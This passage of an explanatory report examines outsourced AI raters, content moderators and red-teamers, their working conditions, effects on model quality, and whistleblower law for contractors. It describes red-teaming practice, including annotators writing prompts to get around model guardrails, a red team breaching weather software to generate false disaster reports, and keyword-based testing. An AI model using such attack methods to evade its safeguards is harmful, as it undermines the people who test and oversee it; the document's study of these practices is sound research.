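Raters and labelers shape a model's training data every day, while security failures such as the Mercor breach happen occasionally. Many of these workers say they are poorly trained, have too little time and are held to grading standards they don't understand. It is much less clear how far these conditions damage the models.

### What American raters report

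The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which was organizing raters at one of the vendors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced that poor conditions were widespread in American data work, but this kind of sample can't establish how common they are. The report also has inconsistencies, such as giving the share of respondents who were independent contractors as 23 percent in one passage and 19 percent in another.

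| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you lack the training for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least monthly 37%, never 13% |
| How clear are the standards for staying in good standing? | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| Has a vendor ever suspended you? | Yes 31%, and 88% of these went unpaid meanwhile |

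Forty-six percent of respondents said they get tasks without the necessary training several times a week or more. The report says that most respondents regularly get such tasks, which is true only if once a month counts as regular. Training was unpaid for 56 percent of independent contractors and 10 percent of full-time employees, which gives the contractors a reason to rush through it.

About 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours, and said that any extra time went unpaid. On some Outlier projects, workers lost the whole payment if they didn't finish a task within an hour, which gave those who were still unsure near the deadline a reason to submit a guess.

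More than 60 percent said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time. Doing so protects the data if they would otherwise guess, but only as long as the vendor tolerates it.

Raters also had trouble challenging a bad grade. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their answer down. Managers suggested that the worker do more tasks to raise their average instead of appealing. This may restore the worker's score, but it leaves the reviewer's mistake in the data.

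Another former Outlier worker lost access to their account for three months. Outlier cited a violation of its community guidelines, and support sent what looked like an automated reply. A manager who knew the worker eventually restored the account. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them by mistake.

Many respondents still wanted to keep these jobs. They valued working from home at hours they chose, especially if they had a disability or cared for someone.

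### Pressure from clients

SOMO found that a single client sometimes provides 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the large technology companies each use several vendors and can move work between them. These findings help explain the time pressure, although SOMO did not analyze the contracts themselves.

Google provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue until it ended the company's contract in 2024. Google said it was making its operations more efficient. A year earlier, American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Other vendors could reasonably conclude from the timing that higher costs are risky, though it does not prove that Google ended the contract because of the raise. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, before the company had secured the project, a manager responsible for Google rating projects warned staff, "You better get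 your times down or you won't have a job".

Amazon checks the cybersecurity of the labeling firms in its cloud marketplace and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. SOMO found no sign that Amazon considers working conditions, even though poor conditions, such as time limits that are too short, can ruin the labels Amazon's customers buy.

Many workers do not know who the client is. Dias found projects listed under nicknames, including one called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security camera footage. A labeler who doesn't know what a system is for can't tell which mistakes would be dangerous. Missing a parked car in a satellite image, for example, matters little if the system maps vegetation but could matter a great deal if it has a military use.

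Unlike the surveys, the international research project Data Workers' Inquiry has workers investigate their own workplaces. It has helped 19 workers do this in six countries, including Venezuela, Kenya and Syria. Yasser Yousef Alrayes made a film about the poor training of Syrian annotators, and Mophat Okinyi studied what happened after Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. Because the participants chose their own questions, their work can reveal problems that an outside researcher would not think to ask about, but it can't show how common those problems are.

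Kenyan labelers say they lost access to Remotasks without receiving money they had earned. Its parent company, Scale AI, says it closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for all completed tasks, according to an AFP report reproduced by Casilli in *New Report by AFP*.

Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores online work platforms, found that seven platforms, including Prolific, had clear and accessible terms. Eight others scored 2 or less out of 10. Fairwork awards points only when it finds evidence, so a low score may partly reflect a platform's secrecy.

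### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

In 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees or specialist experience, including writers and teachers, according to Business Standard. GlobalLogic and its subcontractors supplied them. According to a WIRED investigation cited in Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, raters hired by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other agencies earned $18 to $22.

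One rater who had learned to judge answers for accuracy, tone and relevance told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer soon began switching her without warning to different tasks each day, few of which used those skills. Biologists with PhDs did the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. In a Guardian article reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a rater said that tighter time limits made her doubt the quality of her work.

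Google's late-2024 rule told raters to judge the parts of a specialized answer they understood instead of skipping it. Even conscientious raters can misjudge answers under this rule. A rater at Cynet, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, described a model that had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain psychiatric drugs. The rater called this "completely false", but clinical trials have found that ginkgo extract can reduce the symptoms. The model may have overstated the evidence, and patients who treat themselves may delay seeing a doctor. Even so, a rater without medical training could easily have marked a partly correct answer as made up. Under the old rule, the rater should have passed it to someone who knew the subject.

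In 2025 GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in at least two rounds, or about one in seven if The Nation's count of about 1,400 raters was still accurate. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system to do the rating automatically. Such a system would be cheaper and would not get tired, but it would learn any mistakes the raters shared, and fewer people would remain to notice them.

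Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. SOMO notes that Google and Meta have used this argument in court when data workers tried to hold them responsible as employers. Whatever its legal merits, the argument does not settle who is responsible for the quality of the ratings, because Google wrote the rule on specialized answers and no subcontractor could have changed it.

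### OpenAI and Sama in Kenya

In the best-known case of outsourced labeling, the vendor Sama paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review tens of thousands of passages of toxic text for OpenAI, according to a 2023 TIME report recounted in Stanford Social Innovation Review. OpenAI used the labels to train ChatGPT to detect and filter such language.

Developers now also pay specialists, such as the super raters and Mercor's doctors and lawyers, to write and grade difficult answers. Kenyan workers have formed the Data Labelers Association, which AFP reported was considering legal action against Remotasks.

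Legal protection has changed less. In a separate assessment of Sama, Fairwork (2025) wrote that data work still had no binding regulation or global standards. It also described a court case in which 35 Kenyan technology workers were challenging a draft business law that they saw as endorsing exploitation. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi advocacy group, said in Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that the Kenyan government lags behind because it wants to attract outsourcing investment.

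Sama's record is mixed. Fairwork had earlier found unpaid overtime, short contracts and "a broader culture of fear" at the company, and Sama's managers promised improvements in response. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) treats continuing lawsuits as a sign that the problems persist, though a lawsuit may concern events from years earlier.

The case is strong evidence about working conditions at Sama, but none of these findings measures how accurate the labels were. Because badly paid people can still work carefully, the case is weak evidence about ChatGPT's filter.

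### How poor conditions could damage a model

Rushed ratings do the most harm when they are biased in the same direction. Suppose the correct answer in a pair is less fluent than the wrong one, and 70 percent of careful raters still choose it. If a share *r* of ratings comes from people who judge by fluency alone, the correct answer wins 0.7(1 − *r*) of the comparisons. When *r* is more than about 29 percent, this falls below half, and the reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher in such cases.

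In May 2023 an Appen worker warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the Guardian article. The worker had seen the work firsthand, but the warning was a prediction. AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not test any models either, so their survey can't show how close any developer is to the 29 percent in the example.

*Answers written with AI* can cause a similar problem. The Brazilians who checked posts for Meta had about 90 seconds for each one and earned $3.50 for a completed hour, so asking ChatGPT was an obvious way to keep up. Dias does not estimate how many did so. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes". Those raters were helping to improve Gemini, so if it had made a factual error and repeated it when a rater asked,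 the rater would have approved the error.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite research suggesting that training on AI-generated content can cause "model collapse", a decline in a model's quality and reliability. This research applies most directly to raters who use a chatbot to write sample answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better adds no new text to the training data, but submits the chatbot's judgment as a human one.

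Fake accounts hide who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier. The buyer of a German teacher's account may speak poor German or know nothing about teaching, or may do the work well, but the client would see only the teacher's profile. The market exists partly because platforms restrict work by country, which keeps out some qualified people.

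A bought rater account is also a security problem. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview reportedly relied on one contract worker's legitimate access, and someone who buys a rater's account similarly gets access granted to a legitimate worker. A hostile buyer could copy confidential instructions or submit false ratings.

When experienced raters leave, they take with them knowledge that the written guidelines do not contain, such as how earlier raters settled an ambiguous case. The median respondent to the American survey had been with their employer for a year, and only 21 percent had stayed for more than three. Injury data from mining suggest that experience at a particular site can matter more than experience in the industry. The same may be true of rating projects, but the comparison is only suggestive, because knowing a tunnel is not much like knowing a guideline.

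### Test questions and duplicate ratings

Vendors often check raters by mixing in questions that already have an answer key, but the key may contain mistakes. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas said the company expected 97 percent accuracy based on documents that did not cover many of the answers she had to rate. If 4 percent of the key is wrong, a rater who answers every question correctly scores 96 percent and misses that target. Raters who want to keep their jobs therefore have to learn to give the key's answers, including the wrong ones.

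Good raters can also fail an accuracy test by chance. A rater whose true accuracy is 97 percent has a 35 percent chance of scoring below 97 on a test of 100 questions. If the vendor suspends everyone who falls short, it will lose many good raters. It could avoid this by requiring several poor results in a row before suspending anyone, although careless raters would then stay longer.

Another control is to give several people the same task and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The majority of three is right 90 percent of the time. If time pressure makes them guess on a third of the questions, each is right only 70 percent of the time. The majority of three is then right 78 percent of the time, and it takes nine raters to get back to 90 percent. In this example, a client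 that shortens the time limit saves money only if it accepts worse data or cuts the time per rating by more than two-thirds.

Duplicate ratings are more misleading when raters share a source of error. If three raters all submit the same chatbot's answer, and the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, so is the majority. But because the three always agree, the vendor may think their answers are unusually reliable.

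### Screen monitoring and the Outlier complaints

Monitoring a rater's screen can detect chatbot use and some kinds of account sharing, which test questions and duplicate ratings may miss. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Outlier's August 2026 notice, the company captures the screen about once a minute on some projects. These captures can include private messages or other tabs. Outlier normally deletes the captures after seven days. Its automated system can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases because of a single capture.

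With so many captures, even a very accurate system would accuse some honest people. A full-time worker would produce about 2,400 captures a week, or 125,000 a year. If the system wrongly flagged one capture in a million, and errors were independent, the worker would have a 12 percent chance of at least one false accusation in a year. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the chance would be 21 percent in a single week. Outlier could reduce the harm by having a person review each flag before withholding pay.

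On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. Scale AI has no main office in the European Union, so the complaints did not go to a single lead regulator, as Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains. They make three allegations:

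- Trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook collect information about workers while they use the platform. Researchers found up to 19 trackers and said that some records could be used to replay a work session.
- Workers have to prove their identity repeatedly with official documents and videos of their faces.
- Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for copies of their data.

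*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (noyb, 2026) puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000. The complaints do not establish how many of them Outlier tracked.

Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says workers know about and consent to its practices. It says monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidential material and ensures accurate pay. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

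The company's answer on consent is weaker than its answer on fraud. In its own screen-monitoring notice, the company relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis under European privacy law. It must weigh those interests against the interests of the people it monitors. Workers may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

The black market in accounts gives Scale AI a real reason to check identities, but not to run an advertising tracker on a page where someone is rating a model, since such trackers do not verify who the worker is. They could also undermine the confidentiality that Scale AI says it is protecting. If a tracker sends page details to Meta, it could reveal something about a project for one of Meta's competitors. The published summaries of the complaints do not establish that this has happened.

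Outlier may not be unusual, since Northeastern University researchers found that all nine workplace monitoring platforms they tested shared workers' names, email addresses or other identifying details with outside companies. Identity checks and screen captures also leave a vendor holding more data that a breach could expose. Workers suing Mercor allege that it held this kind of data.

### Paid training, feedback and stable teams

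To improve their work, raters want vendors to pay them for training, explain why a task failed and stop changing the instructions. An American fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of unusable work, and described instructions being revised three or four times in quick succession. Feedback takes little extra work when a reviewer has already decided what was wrong, and one worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters can't improve without it.

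Research on physical work gives some support to having the host company train contract workers and to keeping the same workers for longer. Google could have the staff who write a guideline train the raters directly and answer their questions. That would shorten the chain of communication from Google through GlobalLogic to a subcontractor, and Google's staff would learn sooner when a guideline did not work.

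Higher pay might help vendors keep experienced raters, but its effect on accuracy is harder to predict. A raise would do little for the accuracy of a rater who still had only five minutes to read an essay. Appen told SOMO that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025, but Dias, who reports this, gives no figures for quality before and after.

Developers could test these changes much more cheaply than oil companies can test safety practices. A developer could randomly give some raters five minutes per task and others ten, then compare their answers with those of experts. It would need about 1,100 ratings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. The ratings would take about 275 hours in total and cost a little over $4,000 at the American survey's median wage of $15 an hour. The experts would cost extra, and the developer would need somewhat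 more ratings because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The same design would work for paid training or feedback. Testing stable teams would take longer, but vendors that already record each rater's start date and test scores could begin by checking whether accuracy rises with time on a project.

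## Outsourced content moderators and red-teamers

Content moderators and red-teamers look at violent, sexual and hateful material for a living. Moderators find it in users' posts, and red-teamers try to make a model produce it. Like raters, many of them work for vendors. There is some evidence that companies resist red-teamers' findings, and good evidence that moderation can make people ill. There is little evidence on whether distressed workers miss more harmful material.

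### From a finding to a fix

A platform can train automatic moderation software on thousands of moderators' decisions about posts. Some contract workers judge an AI model's answers in the same way. At Covalen, a contractor in Dublin, annotators do both moderation and red-teaming. According to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’*, they check material from Meta's AI models against Meta's rules on dangerous and illegal content, and sometimes write elaborate prompts to get around the models' guardrails.

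A red-teamer records the prompt and the harmful answer, and a vendor may check the report before passing it on. Someone at the developer then has to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is and choose a remedy, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or redesigning the product. After that, someone should repeat the attack to see whether the remedy worked.

This routine works best for simple faults. A developer can easily turn one harmful answer into a training example, but fixing a flaw in the system's design may delay the release. Moderators and raters who think a rule is wrong have a similar problem.

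Harmful outputs can also go unnoticed because there are too many for people to read. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts for testing language models. One had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats. At a minute each, reading them would take one person almost 17 years of full-time work. Many of the interviewees therefore used software or other models to pick out the successful attacks, but a person may never see a harmful answer that these tools miss.

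### Pressure to let the defenders win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Five were university researchers, most of the others worked inside technology companies, and only two worked for outsourcing firms. More than half had less than a year's experience. Ren, Cheon and Li found participants through social networks and personal introductions, so the interviews can show that problems exist but not how common they are.

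Both outsourced red-teamers described pressure to let the "blue team", the people defending the system, win. One said his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later. The other man's team, which was testing weather prediction software, got in through a back door, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated false disaster reports. Leaders first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, then angrily ordered the team to stop. The red-teamer said the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

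Timing explains much of this resistance. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework. Employees met resistance too. One, who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup, said people joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. An outside firm presumably also worries about winning the client's next contract, although the paper doesn't quote either outsourced red-teamer saying so.

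Some organizations also narrowed what red-teamers could look for. An expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing else. Such tests are easy to score but would miss a chatbot that gave dangerous advice in polite language. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

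The work often went to people with little authority. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior people may be good at finding faults, but they have little power to insist that someone fix them. One woman said that after men complained or left, managers gradually gave all the testing for AI-generated pornography to women because the managers thought women were less likely to quit. Only two of the 17 participants were women, so her account may not apply beyond her company.

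### The parallel with social media

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that red-teaming is repeating the labor history of content moderation. Many social media platforms first asked their own engineers and other staff to judge harmful posts, and these employees often underestimated the harm to people unlike themselves. The platforms then relied on large numbers of workers in insecure jobs, and many platforms were slow to deal with the psychological effects on those workers.

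AI developers have taken some of the same steps in red-teaming that platforms took in content moderation. Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowd workers attack an early chatbot, and OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4. Gillespie and colleagues also see companies increasingly moving the work to data vendors, often overseas. All four work at Microsoft Research, but their essay uses no internal Microsoft information and does not measure how much red-teaming the vendors do. The parallel with content moderators fits crowd workers best, because the specialist firms that test models' hacking ability have scarcer skills and more bargaining power.

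Employing people directly would not necessarily broaden what red-teamers look for. Fifteen of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were PhD students, only three came from industry, and all had a background in computer science. Ten interviewees reused existing collections of prompts and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One said that a popular collection, BeaverTails, listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most were the same action reworded. Another, who was building a collection about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Even a careful vendor that tests a model with such a collection will miss the harms the collection leaves out.

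### Psychological harm

Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and some have sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues note that symptoms can last long after the work ends, and that the standard American psychiatric manual includes repeated exposure to traumatic material at work among its criteria for PTSD. These cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is among moderators. Gillespie and colleagues give no rates, and they say there is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

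A survey of current moderators could easily underestimate how many develop serious symptoms. Suppose 20 of 100 new moderators develop them, and 10 of those 20 leave, along with 8 of the other 80. A survey would then find symptoms in 10 of the remaining 82, or 12 percent. Evidence from lawsuits has the opposite bias, because people who are ill have more reason to sue. A better study would assess people before they start, follow those who leave as well as those who stay, and compare them with people in similar jobs that do not involve disturbing material.

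Red-teamers face an additional risk because they have to imagine harm as well as see it. Someone testing whether a model would help a sex trafficker may have to study how traffickers behave and then write as one. People who repeatedly act against their own morals can suffer *moral injury*, distress that includes guilt and a worse opinion of themselves. In the Chinese interviews, one red-teamer said he felt he was contributing to his colleagues' mental harm. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support.

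Distress may also weaken the safety process. A moderator who dreads the next video may watch too little of it, and a red-teamer may stop before finding the worst answer. Turnover may also leave a team with less experience, as it can among raters. These effects are inferred, because neither interview study measured accuracy or counted unreported problems, and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues contains no such measurements. Distress could also make some moderators overcautious, so that they remove harmless posts instead of missing harmful ones. A vendor could investigate this by comparing each moderator's scores on test questions before and after weeks of heavy exposure.

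### Meta's moderators in Barcelona

In 2018 Meta began using a contractor in Barcelona to moderate posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. The contractor's owner, the Canadian company Telus, laid off 2,062 workers there in 2025 after Meta ended the contract covering them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The Catalan newspaper Ara reported that Meta's decision had surprised Telus. Meta said it had moved the work to other locations and was not reducing its efforts to review content, according to Fidelity's *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*.

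FIST, a Spanish union, calls the layoffs retaliation and went to court to have them canceled. It says that more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and that some had complained of psychological harm from violent content. In September 2026, lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the layoffs were for economic reasons. The court did not say when it would rule.

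Meta lost a team with up to seven years' experience applying its rules in six languages. Catalan moderators are probably harder to replace in another country than Spanish or French ones. But this doesn't show that users became less safe, because the new teams may have been as large and as good. Meta could measure the effect by checking how often appeals overturned Catalan decisions before and after the move, and comparing the change with the change in a language whose moderators didn't move. The comparison is needed because Meta was also making other changes, such as ending its American fact-checking program that January.

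Meta has since begun replacing moderators with software. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company wanted AI to do more than 90 percent of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year. According to The Journal, Covalen told staff in Dublin in April 2026 that 720 roles were at risk, including more than 500 in AI annotation. The job losses could therefore include people who check Meta's models as well as those who check posts.

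Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they should have left up. They also complained that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian as reporting that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations.

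Meta's average and its employees' complaints can both be right. Suppose human moderators are equally accurate in every language. If the software makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than they do on nine-tenths of posts, but 50 percent more on the tenth written in less common languages, it still makes 13 percent fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Meta's statement gives no figures by language, so it doesn't show whether speakers of Catalan or Hebrew are better or worse off.

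Burne (2026), in *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe online*, reports a former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Automation has a clear advantage for the workers, since it can spare them from viewing the worst material, which can be traumatizing.

### What outside red-teamers can add

Language is one of the best reasons to hire outsiders. An interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a model that was asked whether long phone use would harm a person's eyesight. In English, it warned that the user would inevitably ruin their vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind, while in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee found that models could be safe in a single language but vulnerable to a sentence that switched between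 several. A developer is unlikely to employ enough people to test every combination of languages.

Outside specialists can also judge whether a harmful-looking answer is dangerous. If a model gives instructions for making poison gas, only a specialist can tell whether they would work. Without one, a developer may spend weeks on instructions that are harmless or overlook some that are nearly right. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

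Expert advice can still be wrong for a chatbot. In the Chinese interviews, an engineer described a therapy chatbot that psychologists helped develop. Their questionnaires worked well in clinics but often confused or dissatisfied users when an AI sent them. The company shortened the questionnaires because its users were impatient.

An outsider's fresh perspective is a more debatable advantage. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for faults in places its developers have already thought about. That is plausible, but inside knowledge helps with other attacks. Another researcher used algorithms that generate attack prompts from a model's internal workings, which an outsider may not be able to see. Developers can get both advantages by having insiders and outsiders test separately and then compare results.

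The interviews give less support to the claim that outsiders are independent, since both outsourced red-teamers felt pressure to go easy on the defenders. OpenAI's promise that payment won't depend on the results removes one source of pressure, but a tester may still hope to be hired again. Volunteers, more than 2,000 of whom attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, have less to lose. But they need developers to give them access to the models and act on what they find.

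### Protections and feedback

Companies and event organizers have tried to protect red-teamers with content warnings, breaks, mood checks and the right to refuse a topic. Gillespie and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well these measures work. Refusals also need to be tracked carefully, because if everyone on a team declines to test for child abuse material, the model could be left untested in that area.

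The number of people who use counseling is an unreliable measure of distress. Organizers of the DEF CON event cited the lack of visits to its on-call therapists as a sign that it had been safe. But if 40 of 2,000 volunteers had been distressed, and each had a 5 percent chance of approaching a therapist, there would still have been a 13 percent chance that none of them did. Paid workers may avoid counseling because they fear losing their jobs or missing performance targets. Research on moderators suggests that support from colleagues, friends and family is especially valuable, but nondisclosure agreements can make it harder for workers to talk about their work.

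Automation has so far spared red-teamers less of their work than they hoped. Of the 15 red-teamers Ren and colleagues asked, 11 had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuitable. One of the outsourced red-teamers, however, used ChatGPT to write many versions of each piece of misinformation. His team adopted the method and began to lead the exercises in place of the blue team. The method made the attacks more productive, but he did not say that it made the work less distressing. People also have to label harmful material before anyone can train a tool to recognize it.

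Some companies have red-teamers suggest fixes and discuss them with engineers every day. This should speed up simple fixes, but working so closely may also lead red-teamers to share the engineers' blind spots. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when design changes are easier and less likely to cause conflict. They did not test in their interviews whether starting early leads to more fixes.

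According to Gillespie and colleagues, it is unclear how many of the problems that red-teamers find get fixed. A developer could check this for its own models by logging each problem, recording what it decided to do about it, and asking the original red-teamer to repeat the attack after a fix. The developer would need to include payment for that second attempt in the contract, since the vendor may have moved its workers to another client by then.

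## Whether contract workers can report safety problems

Developers pay red-teamers to find failures, but raters and testers also come across dangers nobody asked them to look for. Whether they speak up depends on whom they can tell, what their contracts forbid and who can end their work. Most laws protect a developer's own staff better than its vendors' staff.

### A dangerous answer that the guidelines ignore

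Suppose a woman in Nairobi rates chatbot answers for a small labeling firm. The firm works for a large vendor, which has a contract with an AI developer in California. One answer recommends that a parent give a feverish child four times the safe dose of a painkiller. Her guidelines require her to score politeness, fluency and completeness, and the answer does well on all three. She can mark it down anyway, but a low score won't show what was wrong, and it may count against her if other raters follow the guidelines.

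A contract worker who notices a safety problem could tell her team leader, who may not want to slow the project down, or use the vendor's comment form if it has one. She could also write to the developer, but she may not know which developer it is because some vendors list projects under nicknames. She could also go to a regulator, a union or a journalist.

A contract worker's confidentiality agreement probably covers the guidelines, the model's answers and the client's name. She could report a safety problem to her team leader without breaking the agreement, but not to a journalist. Writing to the developer would reveal only information the developer already owns, but the vendor may still forbid its workers to contact clients.

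The labeling firm can dismiss a contract worker, the vendor can close her account, and the developer can ask for someone else or cancel the project. A law that binds only her employer, the labeling firm, does not stop the vendor or the developer from ending her work.

The developer may never hear about the painkiller. If the team leader, the labeling firm and the vendor each pass on half of the problems that reach them, the developer hears about one in eight. If ten raters reported the same fault and each report had an independent one-in-eight chance of reaching the developer, there would be a 74 percent chance that at least one did. But the ten raters probably share a vendor, and a single project manager at that vendor could stop every report by deciding that medical accuracy is outside the project's scope.

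### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Developers' own employees have faced restrictive agreements too. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A rater has much less money at stake, but she may depend on it more, and newspapers are less likely to cover her case.

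American law already limits such agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It treats contractors and consultants the same as employees. However, a model can give dangerous advice without anyone having broken a law, and the Act does not protect people who reveal a trade secret to report a danger they don't suspect is illegal.

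### Which workers the laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Early drafts also protected contractors, but the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments made shortly before the final vote.

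The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. A tester at an outside evaluator could argue that her job is to assess these risks, so a developer's contract can't stop her from reporting them. The removal of contractors would make that argument hard to win. LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law does not protect contractors or evaluation providers, although a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

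The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Bad medical advice would not qualify, even if it harmed many children. Covered employees may report a foreseeable risk before harm occurs, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it lists people who report early as unprotected.

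All employees, covered or not, can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. The general law doesn't cover contractors either. Its maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A whistleblower can also sue for damages.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered many more people. Its ban on gagging and retaliation would have applied to both the developer and "a contractor or subcontractor of the developer", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It would also have counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they assessed or managed critical risks. Developers would have had to let their contractors' staff use the same anonymous reporting channel as their own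 employees, with the same protection from retaliation. But the channel was for legal violations, misleading safety statements and undisclosed risks, so a report about the painkiller answer might not have qualified.

Nobody has given a full public explanation of why SB 53 dropped contractors. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies worried that broad coverage would expose trade secrets and let more people misuse the protections. Three business groups also objected to a special whistleblower law for one industry and argued that the "specific and substantial danger" test was too subjective.

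New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a section forbidding large developers to retaliate against employees who disclosed AI risks, as Whistleblower Network News described in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has ten section headings, none of which mentions whistleblowers.

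Whistleblowers in New York will instead rely on the state's general law. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. In 2021 the state extended it to independent contractors and former employees (*New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, Bloomberg Law, 2021). But the law protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". A rater employed by a vendor would be reporting a danger in the client's model, so she might have to argue that her own employer's rating work was part of the danger.

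### The federal proposal and the European directive

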